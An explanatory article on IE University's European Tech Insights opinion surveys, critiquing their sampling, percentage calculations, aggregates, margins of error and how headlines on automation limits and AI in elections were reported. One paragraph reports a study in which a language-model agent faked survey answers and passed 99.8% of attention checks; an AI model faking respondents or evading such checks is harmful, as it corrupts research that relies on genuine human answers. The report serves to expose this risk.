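# European Tech Insights: IE University's 2023 and 2024 surveys of European attitudes to technology and AI

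## What is European Tech Insights, and how were the 2023 and 2024 surveys made?

European Tech Insights is a yearly opinion survey of adults in ten European countries about technology and how governments should handle it. The Center for the Governance of Change, a research and teaching centre at IE University in Madrid, has run it since 2019. The 2023 and 2024 editions each surveyed about 3,000 people. According to the surveys, for example, 68% of Europeans wanted governments to limit automation to save jobs, and about a third of young Europeans would trust an AI app to vote for them. How reliable such figures are depends on who answered and how the Center turned the answers into percentages.

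### The Center and its survey

The Center opened in 2018, according to IE University's *Irene Blázquez-Navarro appointed as the new Director*, a staff announcement. Its founders believed that the gap between the challenges people face and their readiness to meet them was widest in emerging technology, as they explained in IE University's *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019). The Center studies the political, economic and social effects of new technology, proposes remedies for the unwanted ones, and runs executive programs for public institutions and companies. According to its home page, IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025), the survey aims to show governments and companies what citizens regard as legitimate and what technological future they may be ready to accept.

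The survey's countries and questions have changed over the years. IE University's web page on the first edition gives the number of countries as eight but lists only seven. *European concerns over data privacy decline* (Modern Diplomacy, 2020) reports that the second edition reached 2,883 people in 11 countries, in January and again in April 2020. The Center writes new questions each year. Up to 2024, the only exception was the automation question, which asks whether governments should limit automation by law to save jobs.

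The 2023 edition had 20 questions on the governance of technology, the data economy, generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) and the life sciences. The 2024 edition had 24 questions on AI in elections, technology in public services, governments' digital readiness, new consumer technologies and the space race. Carlos Luca de Tena, the Center's executive director, and Darío García de Viedma, its associate director, wrote both reports. Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical, an online network for public servants that partnered with the Center in 2024, co-wrote that year's report with them.

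IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) covers 3,010 adults in the same ten countries, surveyed in October 2025, and no longer includes the automation question. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, but one could still come, since the Center announced the 2025 edition on 14 December 2025.

### Who answered

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2023* (2023) reports the answers 3,003 adults gave in August 2023. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) reports the answers of 3,006 adults. It gives no fieldwork date, but the fieldwork must have ended before the Center released the results on 21 October 2024. Both surveys covered Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which left the European Union in 2020. "Europeans" in the two reports means adults in those ten countries.

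The respondents belonged to standing survey panels. Netquest, a company that runs such panels, and its affiliates had recruited them through social media, direct mail and referrals from other members. They received small non-cash rewards for each survey. Researchers call this an opt-in panel because its members volunteer. For a random sample, researchers draw addresses or telephone numbers from a list that covers nearly everyone, then try to reach those people, including those who would never sign up for surveys. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, interviewed nationally representative samples by telephone in eight of the ten countries in 2025.

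According to both method pages, the samples "maintained a representative balance" by age, gender, region and education, but neither page explains how. A panel company can set quotas, for example by admitting no more women over 65 in northern Italy once it has enough of them. Analysts can also apply weights afterwards, counting each answer from an under-represented group as slightly more than one person. Surveys often use both methods, but the reports don't show whether the Center used weights.

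The pages also omit the sample size for each country, the margin of error, the number of missing answers and any description of checks for careless respondents, all of which pollsters commonly publish.

Ten equal samples would have about 300 people each, and the 2025 report suggests that the Center uses equal samples. When people were asked whether they would prefer a fallible human boss or a flawless AI one, eight of the ten country figures matched a whole number of people out of 300, such as 93.7% (281 people) and 90.3% (271). Only three in ten one-decimal percentages match in this way, and weighted results usually wouldn't. The 2025 country results were therefore probably unweighted counts of about 300 people. The 2023 and 2024 surveys had almost the same total sample size, so they probably used the same design. For comparison, Ipsos (2025) interviewed roughly 1,000 adults per country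 for a 21-country AI survey on behalf of Google.

### From answers to percentages

In both years the Center treated "don't know" and blank answers as missing data and excluded them before calculating percentages, so each published figure is a share of the people who gave a usable answer to that question.

Suppose a survey asks 300 people in one country a yes-or-no question, and 135 (45%) say they don't know, 99 say yes and 66 say no. The published result is 60% yes (99 of the 165 who said yes or no), although only 33% of the whole sample said yes. Both figures are accurate, but a headline that "60% of people" agree wrongly applies the 60% to the whole sample.

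Nobody outside the Center knows how many answers it dropped, but evidence suggests that many Europeans have no settled view of AI. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, an article for the magazine Social Europe, reports a survey by the polling firm Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. Asked about the merits of AI, 41% of Germans, 43% of Poles, 44% of the French and 45% of both Italians and Hungarians gave a neutral answer or said they did not know. All of these countries except Hungary are in the IE survey. These percentages don't estimate how many answers the Center dropped, because they combine neutral people with unsure ones and concern a broader judgement than most IE questions do. But they show how large the undecided group can be when a questionnaire offers neutral and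 "don't know" options. Pew Research Center (2025), by contrast, prints a column for "don't know" and refusals beside the substantive answers, so every percentage refers to the full sample.

Many of the IE questions also force a choice between substantive answers, with no middle option, so a person with mixed feelings has to pick a side or be left out of the result. The automation question, for example, allows only yes or no. But some questions did have a middle option. In 2023 people could call themselves "neutral" about their ability to spot AI-made fakes, and the 2024 question about hackers and elections included "neither likely nor unlikely".

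The 2025 IE survey asked whether AI was more likely to make respondents' working lives easier or to threaten their jobs and income, and the answers split 55% to 45%. A survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries, six of them also in the IE survey, let people answer "both" when asked about generative AI and their jobs. On average, about a third said both, a third saw an opportunity and a third saw a threat, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*. The wording differs, so the results are not strictly comparable, but a third of the population in the IE survey's countries could easily hold both views too.

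The reports then combine the country results into a "European aggregate". Neither report explains the calculation, but the published aggregates are close to a plain average of the country figures. On the 2023 automation question, the ten country figures average 68.4%, and the report gives 68%. On the 2024 question about the voting app, the country figures average 21.1%, and the report gives 21.2%. Each country therefore counts about equally, so Estonia's 1.4 million people have about as much influence on the result as Germany's 84 million.

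Giving each country equal weight matters most when large and small countries disagree. Weighting the voting-app answers by rough population figures lowers the aggregate from 21% to about 18%, because Britain, France and Spain were all well below the average. The reports use the equal average to describe the typical European, but it is better suited to describing a typical country. GovAI, a research organisation, weighted the results of its own 2023 survey on AI in Europe to account for differences in population between countries.

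### How large is the margin of error?

A sample differs from the population it comes from by luck alone. If the sample is random, the usual measure of that luck is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people who answered. The factor 1.96 sets the range wide enough to contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 such samples. The margin is largest when opinion splits evenly, at p = 0.5, so pollsters normally quote that case.

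For n = 3,000, the square root of 0.25/3,000 is 0.0091, and the margin is 1.8 percentage points. For one country with 300 respondents, the margin is 5.7 points, and if only 180 of them gave a usable answer, it grows to 7.3. The difference between two figures has a larger margin than either figure alone, because both have sampling error. Two countries with 300 respondents each have to differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and two yearly aggregates by about 2.5. The age groups are small as well. If people aged 18 to 24 made up a tenth of the sample, roughly their share of the adult population, there were about 300 of them across all ten countries. The 2024 report prints its results to a tenth of a point, which is far more precise than samples of this size can support.

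All of this assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel doesn't use. Quotas can give the panel the right number of older people or graduates, but the older people who join an online panel may still differ from those who don't in their attitudes to technology, which the survey is meant to measure. The error from self-selection doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and the formula leaves it out.

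American research gives some idea of its size. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of Pew Research Center checked three opt-in samples and three randomly recruited panels against 28 facts from government statistics and other high-quality sources. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and the randomly recruited panels by 2.6. The opt-in errors were largest among Hispanic adults and adults under 30.

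### False answers and AI-written ones

Some of that error comes from people who do not answer seriously. Panel members earn a reward for finishing, and a few click through without reading or misstate who they are. Mercer, Courtney Kennedy and Scott Keeter described the effect in *Online Opt-In Polls Can Produce Misleading Results* (2024). When Pew asked members of an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes, though the true figure is practically zero. They also re-examined a widely reported opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same statement to its own randomly recruited panel, 3% of that age group agreed.

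Random answers pull every survey result towards 50%, which inflates rare opinions and slightly lowers common ones. Suppose t is the true share who would say yes, and a fraction q of respondents choose between yes and no at random. The survey will then report (1 − q) × t + q × 0.5. With q at 10%, a true 70% becomes 68%, while a true 5% becomes 9.5%, nearly double. If the careless respondents instead say yes to everything, as some do to avoid being screened out of paid surveys, the 5% becomes 14.5%. Unusual opinions among the young, such as readiness to let an app cast one's vote, are among the findings most at risk.

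Language models can now also fake responses to online surveys. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that fills in online questionnaires while keeping to an assigned personality. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless people and bots. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to reverse the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The study shows that this kind of faking is possible, but does not measure how many panel members already do it. The IE surveys of 2023 and 2024 came before agents of this quality were common, so the risk is greater for the 2025 edition and for comparisons between it and earlier years.

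There is still a good case for opt-in panels. They make it affordable to put the same questions to people in ten countries within a short period. A small university centre could hardly do this with random samples. People may also answer more frankly on a screen than to an interviewer. A panel whose results are off in the same direction every year can still measure change fairly well, provided that the recruiting stays the same. The American studies also do not show how accurate Netquest's European panels are. An error of six points would leave a majority of 70% intact, but it could wipe out a lead of 53 to 47 or the gap between two neighbouring countries.

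YouGov polling also points the same way as the IE surveys. YouGov asked people in seven of the ten countries whether effective regulation of AI mattered more than encouraging its development. Between 55% and 73% chose regulation and only 11% to 20% chose development, as Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz (2025) reported for Euronews. This agreement is reassuring about the direction of opinion, but less so about exact percentages, since YouGov also relies on a panel that people choose to join.

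### The 47 public servants

The 2024 edition included a second survey, of government employees. Apolitical invited members of its network and received 47 usable responses from the ten countries, fewer than five per country on average. Its launch statement, *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”* (2024), calls this a "small sample", and the method page refers to a "qualitative focus". The report nonetheless prints the results as percentages beside those of the 3,006 citizens and describes some of them as overwhelming majorities.

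For example, 73.9% of public servants (34 of 46) expected AI to play a mostly bad role in elections. The formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.739 × 0.261/46), or about 13 points, so even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 87%.

Missing answers have a large effect in a group as small as the 47 public servants. Asked whether AI had ever influenced their own vote, 21.1% said yes. With 47 people or fewer, only 8 answers out of 38 or 4 out of 19 give that percentage, so at least nine of the 47, nearly a fifth, did not answer this yes-or-no question.

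The sample was not random either. Apolitical offers its members online courses, including some on digital government and AI. People who join such a network and volunteer for a technology survey probably know and care more about technology than most government employees do.

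## Do Europeans want AI and automation regulated, and by whom?

About seven in ten people who gave an answer in 2023 and 2024 wanted governments to limit automation by law to save jobs. Support rose by 10 percentage points between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off. In 2023, more respondents trusted the European Union to regulate AI than trusted their own government or technology companies. They agreed much less about what the EU should do.

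### The EU's role

IE University began its 2023 survey by asking what role the EU should play in technological development. Given four options, 34% of respondents said the EU should lead in creating new technologies, 30% said it should set rules for technology globally, 24% said it should encourage competition with less regulation, and 12% said it should play no role.

The report adds up every group except the last and concludes that 88% of Europeans want the EU to have an active role, but more than a quarter of that 88% wanted less regulation. Only 30% of all respondents picked the one answer that called for rules. Respondents could choose only one answer, so the 34% who wanted the EU to lead in new technologies may have favoured strict rules or hardly any.

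In Estonia, 87% wanted an active role by this count, but 46% chose more competition and less regulation, and only 17% chose global rules. In France, 42% chose global rules and 18% chose less regulation. In Spain, 43% chose leading and 43% chose rule-setting.

The report's highlights page overstates the result further, giving 88% as the share of Europeans who both hope for an active EU and trust the EU more than their own governments to regulate AI. The share who trusted the EU more was 44%.

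Two thirds of respondents (66%) wanted the internet to be global and open with universal rules, 25% wanted each country to set its own rules, and 9% wanted no regulation. Asked what mattered more online, 79% chose protection from harmful or offensive content and 21% chose freedom to post without strict rules. Most (68%) said they would immediately remove an app from their phones if the EU advised people to do so over privacy concerns.

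### Who should regulate AI?

The question on trust was "Who do you trust most to regulate Artificial Intelligence?" The answer options were the EU, the respondent's own government, and corporations such as Microsoft or Google.

| Country | EU | Own government | Corporations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Estonia | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| Italy | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| Poland | 47% | 20% | 33% |
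| Romania | 44% | 15% | 41% |
| Netherlands | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Germany | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Sweden | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| France | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| United Kingdom | 25% | 51% | 24% |
| European aggregate | 44% | 28–29% | 28–29% |

IE University points out that the UK was the only country where a majority trusted its own government most. The UK had left the EU by 2023, so the EU was a foreign regulator for Britons. The French also preferred their own government to the EU, by 39% to 33%. Across the nine EU member states surveyed, the unweighted averages were 45% for the EU, 29% for corporations and 26% for national governments.

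Romanians were unusual in trusting corporations almost as much as the EU, and their own government far less than either. Distrust of their government may have influenced those who chose the EU as much as trust in the EU did.

The 44% is the EU's share of first choices among three candidates. It doesn't show that 44% of Europeans think the EU regulates AI well, because the question didn't measure how much respondents trusted any of the three. There was no "none of them" option, so someone who thought all three would do the job badly could still have picked the EU as the least bad.

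### The aims of regulation, and who answers for harm

Asked for the main goal of AI regulation, 34% of respondents chose transparency and accountability, 33% personal privacy, 27% human rights and 6% the removal of bias. The one-point lead is well within the margin of error, though the report puts transparency and accountability at the forefront. The lead also depends on Estonia, where 60% chose transparency, against 23% to 41% elsewhere. Without Estonia, privacy leads by 35% to 32%. Privacy was well ahead in France (49%) and came first in Germany and the Netherlands (40% each).

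Most respondents would blame an algorithm or robot's creators (44%) or the person or organisation using it (31%) if it caused harm. Another 19% would blame governments for failing to regulate effectively, and 6% said no one is responsible because the algorithms act on their own. Italians were the most likely to blame governments (33%) and Estonians the least (9%). Here too people had to pick one answer, so the survey didn't measure how many would divide responsibility between the creators and the user.

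### "Restrictions on AI", or limits on automation?

The best-known result of the 2023 edition is that 68% of those who answered said yes when the Center asked, "Should UK and European governments limit automation by law in order to save jobs ..."

IE University announced this result under the headline *Survey reveals that 68% of Europeans want government restrictions on AI* (2023). A separate press release added "to protect jobs" to the headline, which is closer to the survey question. But the question doesn't mention AI. Automation includes factory robots, self-service tills and driverless trains, many of which use little or no AI. Much of what people want AI laws to cover, such as faked videos or biased decisions, has nothing to do with saving jobs. Someone could consistently want strict rules on AI and no limits on automation, or the reverse.

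The wording also favours a yes. It mentions two benefits of a limit, saved jobs and less unemployment, but no drawbacks, such as higher prices or slower wage growth. It doesn't define the limit either, so some respondents may have pictured a ban on replacing workers and others a tax on robots.

The 2023 announcement also says that 60% would let governments and companies share personal data to counter global threats, and places this finding "amid the Israel-Gaza conflict". But the Center surveyed people in August 2023, before the war began in October.

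### Support by country, 2022 to 2024

The 2023 report gives the figures for 2022 and 2023, and the 2024 report adds those for 2024. The column of published changes comes from the 2023 report.

| Country | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change 2022–23, in points | The same change as published | Change 2023–24, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 45.6% | 35.2% | 61.8% | −10.4 | −22.7% | +26.6 |
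| France | 81.4% | 82.9% | 71.4% | +1.5 | +1.8% | −11.5 |
| Germany | 45.1% | 57.5% | 56.1% | +12.4 | +27.6% | −1.4 |
| Italy | 55.8% | 75.3% | 70.5% | +19.5 | +34.9% | −4.8 |
| Netherlands | 53.4% | 62.9% | 67.8% | +9.5 | +17.9% | +4.9 |
| Poland | 58.8% | 70.9% | 72.0% | +12.1 | +20.6% | +1.1 |
| Romania | 68.4% | 71.1% | 72.1% | +2.7 | +3.9% | +1.0 |
| Spain | 72.3% | 81.7% | 77.3% | +9.4 | +13% | −4.4 |
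| Sweden | 49.7% | 74.7% | 70.7% | +25.0 | +50.2% | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 50.9% | 71.6% | 73.0% | +20.7 | +40.7% | +1.4 |
| European aggregate | 58% | 68% | 69.4% | +10 | +18% | +1 |

According to the 2023 report, support "spiked by 18%". This is a relative change, equal to a rise of 10 percentage points from 58%. A reader could easily mistake it for a rise of 18 points, which would mean that support had started at 50%. Sweden's "+50.2%" is a rise of 25 points, from half of respondents to three quarters. The university's announcement gave the Swedish figure without the starting and final percentages.

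The relative change also depends on which answer is measured. Between 2022 and 2023, "yes" rose from 58% to 68%, an increase of about 18%, while "no" fell from 42% to 32%, a decrease of about 24%. Both answers changed by 10 percentage points. The Center had used points for this question two years earlier, when it reported growth of 19 points in Spain.

The 47 public servants surveyed in 2024 held very different views from the citizens. IE University reports that 32 of the 43 who answered opposed limits.

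### Before 2022

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) asked almost the same question in nine of the ten countries, all but Romania. It found 47% in favour, 34% against and 19% who didn't know, and reported that 44% had been in favour in 2020. The report called the 47% a majority, though it was less than half.

Support was probably flat from 2021 to 2022 and rose only afterwards. Most of the apparent growth since 2021 comes from a change in how the percentages were calculated. The 2021 edition counted the people who didn't know, and the later reports leave them out. Leaving them out for 2021 too gives 47/(47 + 34), or 58%, the same as the figure for 2022. The 2022 figures do appear to leave them out, since with the 2021 figures recalculated this way, Germany comes to 45% in both years and Spain to 70% and 72%.

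Young people were keener on limits than older people. In 2021, 53% of those aged 18 to 24 supported limits and 27% opposed them, while among people over 64, 40% supported them and 45% opposed them. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2020* (2020) describes a similar divide. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 report gives the answers by age, so it is unclear whether this pattern held after generative AI arrived.

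The first edition, in 2019, used a different question and panel. IE University found that 72% of respondents, and 83% of those in Germany, would support limits on the number of jobs that businesses can replace with machines. Two years later, only 35% of Germans said yes to the automation question, or 45% excluding those who didn't know. Opinion may have shifted, but the change of question and panel explains at least part of a gap that wide, so the 2019 figure doesn't belong in the same series.

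### What changes if countries count by population?

The population-weighted European aggregate is the sum of each country's percentage multiplied by its population, divided by the total population of the ten countries. The populations, rounded and in millions, are 84 for Germany, 68 each for France and the UK, 59 for Italy, 48 for Spain, 37 for Poland, 19 for Romania, 18 for the Netherlands, 10.5 for Sweden and 1.4 for Estonia.

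This gives about 60% for 2022, 72% for 2023 and 69% for 2024. The rise from 2022 to 2023 becomes slightly larger, at 12 points, and the small rise from 2023 to 2024 becomes a fall of about 3 points. France accounts for roughly two thirds of that fall.

Even the equal-weight rise in 2024 comes entirely from Estonia, since the average of the other nine countries fell from 72% to 70%. Neither the one-point rise nor the three-point fall is large enough to rule out chance with confidence, so support probably stayed about level in 2024. IE University also describes the result as in line with previous years.

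### What happened in Estonia?

Estonian support fell from 45.6% to 35.2%, then rose to 61.8%. That 27-point rise is far more than the roughly 8 points that chance could explain with about 300 respondents each year. Even with only 180 usable answers each year, chance could explain only about 10 points.

The jump looks even stranger next to the earlier editions. Excluding respondents who didn't know, Estonian support was 43% in 2020 and 33% in 2021. Support therefore stayed between 33% and 46% in four surveys and reached 62% in the fifth.

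Estonians may really have changed their minds. Economic shocks can shift opinion on this question quickly. In China, which the 2020 edition also covered, support doubled from 27% to 54% after the pandemic began. But Estonia's neighbours on the list showed no similar change in 2024, and in 2025 IE University found that Estonians were the most optimistic of the ten nations about AI at work, with 67% expecting it to make their working lives easier rather than threaten their jobs.

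A change in the people surveyed or in the translation seems at least as likely. If Netquest switched to another affiliate in Estonia, it could have reached a different kind of respondent. More people would also agree if the Estonian translation used a verb closer to "regulate" than to "restrict".

Dropping the "don't know" answers could hardly explain the difference between 35% and 62% on its own. Suppose that in 2023 30% of all Estonian respondents said yes and 55% said no, which makes yes 35% of the usable answers. For the same 30% to become 62% of usable answers, the share saying no would have to fall to about 18%, and more than half the sample would have to be undecided.

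The Estonian figure for 2024 may also be a simple mistake. If someone swapped yes and no in the Estonian data, the true figure would be 38.2%, in the middle of the earlier range. The error would have to be in the data and not just in the chart, because the ten printed figures average 69.3%, close to the published 69.4%, whereas they would average 66.9% with 38.2% for Estonia. There is no direct evidence of such an error, and only the Center's raw data could confirm it or rule it out. Until someone checks that data, the 2024 figure is a poor basis for any claim about Estonian opinion.

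### Did ChatGPT cause the rise in 2023?

The 2023 report suggests that support grew "possibly due to" popular generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. The timing fits, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and support rose in nine of the ten countries after probably being flat the year before. The 10-point rise is also far larger than chance would produce.

The differences between countries are harder to reconcile with this explanation. People in all ten countries could read about ChatGPT at the same time, yet support rose by 25 points in Sweden and by 3 in Romania, and it fell by 10 in Estonia. Support in France, at 81%, had little room to rise, but it had plenty in Romania and Estonia. Support had also swung widely before ChatGPT existed. Between 2020 and 2021 it rose by 19 points in Spain and fell by 8 in Germany. In 2024, when far more people had used such tools, support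 did not grow further.

The survey could not have identified the cause, because the Center didn't ask respondents why they wanted limits or whether they had used ChatGPT. It also published no comparison between people whose jobs are more and less exposed to AI. ChatGPT probably contributed, but high inflation and worries about the economy in 2022 and 2023 could have had the same effect, and how much ChatGPT contributed is unknown.

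### What other questions suggest

The 2025 edition has no question on automation, but it includes a new one on the pace of technological change in Europe. 33% of respondents said that it was too fast, 47% about right and 20% too slow. This suggests much less concern than the 69% support for legal limits, probably partly because the question offered a middle answer. Germans, who were the least keen on limiting automation in 2024, were the most likely to find change too slow (42%).

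Fewer people fear for their own jobs than support limits. In 2025, 45% saw AI mainly as a threat to their job and income, though in France 67% did. People may want to protect other workers, or their children, without feeling threatened themselves.

Support for regulation, however, doesn't depend on the Center's wording. In the YouGov polling, majorities in all seven countries put regulating AI ahead of encouraging its development, a choice that at least suggests a trade-off. This is better evidence that Europeans want AI regulated than the headline figure of 68%, which came from a question about automation and jobs.

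## What did Europeans say about AI fakes and AI in elections?

In 2023, 46% of respondents doubted that they could tell AI-made fakes from genuine content. In 2024, 40% expected AI to play a mostly bad role in elections. When IE University announced the 2024 results, it cited a higher figure, 67%, but that figure comes from a question about hackers that doesn't mention AI.

### Can people tell AI fakes from genuine content?

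In 2023, IE University told respondents that generative AI can make convincing fakes, such as deepfake videos, and asked how confident they were that they could tell such fakes from genuine human work. 6% were very confident, 21% somewhat confident, 27% neutral, 29% not very confident and 17% not confident at all.

The last two groups add up to 46%, yet the report's summary says that "most citizens" lack confidence. That is true only among people who took a side, 63% of whom lacked confidence. Among people over 75 the share was 52%, but that group was probably small, and the report doesn't give its size. Countries differed far more than age groups, from 28% in Poland to 69% in Estonia.

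The question measures confidence rather than skill, so the Poles may be no better than the Estonians at spotting a fake. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, participants read AI-written political messages. When the messages had no label, 31% thought AI had written them, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. Because the experiment included no human-written messages, it doesn't show whether readers would have judged those differently.

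*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* compared AI imitations of public figures with the real thing. Researchers had a language model answer audience questions from the BBC programme Question Time in the manner of the panel members, and a representative sample of 948 Britons rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) describes an experiment in which 697 people in five countries could not distinguish tweets by GPT-3, a much older model from 2020, from those of real users.

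These experiments all used text, whereas a viewer of a fake video can also judge the face, voice and movement. The IE survey respondents who expressed doubt had good reason to, at least for written content.

### AI art, AI video and labels

In the 2023 survey, 72% also said that paintings, music and writing by AI are not art. Swedes (45%) and Romanians (44%) were the most likely to call them art. These answers don't show how many people enjoy such works or would buy them.

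In 2025, IE University asked whether people would trust the information in a video more, less or the same if they knew it was made with AI. Of those surveyed, 59.9% said less, 34.8% the same and 5.3% more. The share saying less was highest in France (75.3%) and Spain (71.4%), and below half in Italy and Romania. In the same survey, 85.5% wanted apps, videos and adverts to say clearly when a voice or image comes from AI. Support was lowest among those aged 18 to 24 (79.3%) and highest among those over 65 (90.2%). The question didn't mention any cost or difficulty, so broad agreement was likely.

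Labels may tell people that AI wrote a message without making the message less persuasive. In the labelling experiment, the AI-written messages moved readers' support for a policy by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. About 95% of those who saw an AI label believed it, but the messages persuaded them about as much as readers who saw a label naming a human author. The one-point difference was well within the range of chance. People who say they would trust AI-made information less may therefore still be persuaded by it.

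### The five election questions of 2024

IE University began the 2024 survey by asking how AI "will be used in the context of elections". Of those surveyed, 40.1% said mostly in a bad way, such as for disinformation and voter manipulation. The other two options, mostly in a good way, such as helping voters to be better informed, and no role at all, drew less than a third each. Among people aged 18 to 24, 32% expected mostly bad uses, compared with 43% to 45% of those over 55.

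The next question was about targeted political adverts, AI-generated fake news and algorithms that make content go viral. Asked "Do you think your vote has ever been influenced by these tools?", 30.8% of respondents said yes.

Respondents were then asked to imagine an app that uses data about their political opinions to suggest candidates. When asked "Would you trust this app to vote for you if it were possible?", 21.2% said yes. The share fell with age, from about 34% among people under 35 to 28.5% at 35 to 44, 17.7% at 45 to 54, 12.6% at 55 to 64 and 8.8% at 65 and over. Even in the youngest group, about two thirds said no. Careless answers may have raised that group's figure, but they would explain the whole gap with the oldest group only if about six in ten of the under-35s had answered at random.

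When asked whether they trusted polls or AI more to predict election results, 20.7% of respondents chose AI. The share was 27% among people under 45 and 11.3% among those over 65. All respondents had joined a survey panel, so they may think better of surveys than other people do.

The last question began with the statement "Hackers are getting better at breaking into computers," followed by "how likely is it that hackers could change the results of an election?" In total, 66.7% of respondents answered very likely (23.1%) or somewhat likely (43.6%).

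| Country | AI mostly bad for elections | Own vote influenced | Would trust app to vote | Trusts AI over polls | Hackers likely able to change result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 54.3% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 63.5% |
| Spain | 50.7% | 24.2% | 10.5% | 21.2% | 69.8% |
| Germany | 47.5% | 34.3% | 21.0% | 14.0% | 71.1% |
| Italy | 42.0% | 21.0% | 16.4% | 17.2% | 61.1% |
| Sweden | 42.0% | 41.3% | 26.1% | 20.4% | 66.9% |
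| France | 40.7% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 14.2% | 66.9% |
| Netherlands | 33.0% | 31.7% | 30.2% | 25.0% | 55.0% |
| Poland | 33.0% | 52.0% | 33.1% | 21.8% | 74.6% |
| Estonia | 29.0% | 29.6% | 22.0% | 16.9% | 71.5% |
| Romania | 29.0% | 35.5% | 31.4% | 36.4% | 65.7% |
| European aggregate | 40.1% | 30.8% | 21.2% | 20.7% | 66.7% |

Almost the same share of people in Estonia and Germany thought hackers could change an election result, even though Estonians can vote over the internet in national elections and Germans vote on paper. Many respondents were probably expressing general unease about hacking rather than judging their own country's voting system.

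### How did 40% become 67%?

The 2024 report's summary uses the 40% figure. The higher number comes from the university's announcement, *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections*. Its first line correctly connects the 67% with hackers. The text then says that fear of AI misuse in elections is "particularly pronounced" in the UK (54%) and Spain (51%). Those two figures come from the question about AI, for which the overall figure is 40%. The UK was below average on hacking.

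News outlets also conflated hacking with AI manipulation. In *Europeans don't trust AI when it comes to elections*, Davies (2024) wrote for Euronews that the "vast majority" of Europeans fear AI manipulation, but reported the 67% as the share who fear hackers. A day later, TRT World's *67 percent of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections, survey reveals* (2024) gave the same figure as the share worried about AI manipulating election outcomes. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that 67% were concerned about hacking "by AI tech", with the UK "topping the list at 54%", which is impossible if the average is 67%. IE University later wrote on its own website that the 2024 edition showed concern about "hacking of elections through AI", although none of the five questions was about that.

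The survey didn't ask how worried people were, so the 67% doesn't measure fear of AI. A majority of Europeans may still fear AI manipulation, since someone who expects AI mostly to help voters can also worry about deepfakes. Surveys that did ask about worry found high figures. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey of eight countries, including the UK, in which 84% were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. In the EU's autumn 2025 Eurobarometer survey, seven in ten were highly worried about disinformation and AI-made fakes, according to Evangelical Focus' *7 in 10 Europeans 'highly worried' about disinformation and fake AI-created content*.

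In the announcement, Carlos Luca de Tena, the Center's director, made a more cautious claim than the headline, saying there was "no clear evidence yet showing significant shifts in election outcomes". He also said public concern about AI in elections was growing. The survey couldn't show that, because the Center had not asked these questions in earlier years.

### Do people know what influenced their vote?

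The 30.8% who said AI had influenced their vote were answering a question broad enough to cover targeted adverts and algorithms that rank posts. Both are much older than generative AI, and almost everyone who uses social media has seen them. Someone who came to like a candidate after seeing a Facebook advert could truthfully say yes without ever having seen a deepfake. The report's summary describes this as a belief that "AI has influenced their voting behavior", which many readers in 2024 would have taken to mean chatbots and fakes.

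People also can't reliably report what influenced them, because they may not notice it or may not want to admit it. Simon and Altay describe the third-person effect, a well-documented tendency to think that propaganda and misinformation sway other people more than oneself. This would make the 30.8% figure too low. But some respondents may have said yes because they remembered seeing such material, whether or not it influenced them, which would make the figure too high.

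Experiments that measure votes directly usually find that campaigning has small effects. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Brandt School Bulletin's *Why the AI Election Panic Is Missing the Real Threat* describes a European field experiment in which 17 million online advert views changed a party's vote share by less than one percentage point. These results don't prove the 30.8% wrong, since adverts can strengthen a choice a voter has already made, and opposing campaigns can cancel each other out.

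### Why are the most worried countries the least influenced?

Britons were the most likely to expect AI to play a bad role (54.3%) and the least likely to say it had influenced them (13.8%). Poles were among the least likely to expect a bad role (33.0%) and among the most likely to say AI had influenced them (52.0%). Across the ten countries, reported influence tended to be lower where worry was higher, with a correlation coefficient (r) of −0.54. The coefficient ranges from −1 (one figure always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1.

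Ten countries are too few to tell whether the pattern is real. The 95% range for the correlation, r, runs from −0.87 to +0.13, which includes zero (no correlation), and r weakens to −0.35 without the UK.

The relation between influence and the voting app is much stronger, with an r of 0.86 and a range of about 0.5 to 0.97. In countries where more people reported influence, more people would also trust an app to vote for them. Poland is highest on both measures and the UK lowest. Perhaps people who are comfortable with AI see its influence as ordinary help in making up their minds. Or, since both were yes-or-no questions, people in some countries or on some national panels may be more likely to say yes.

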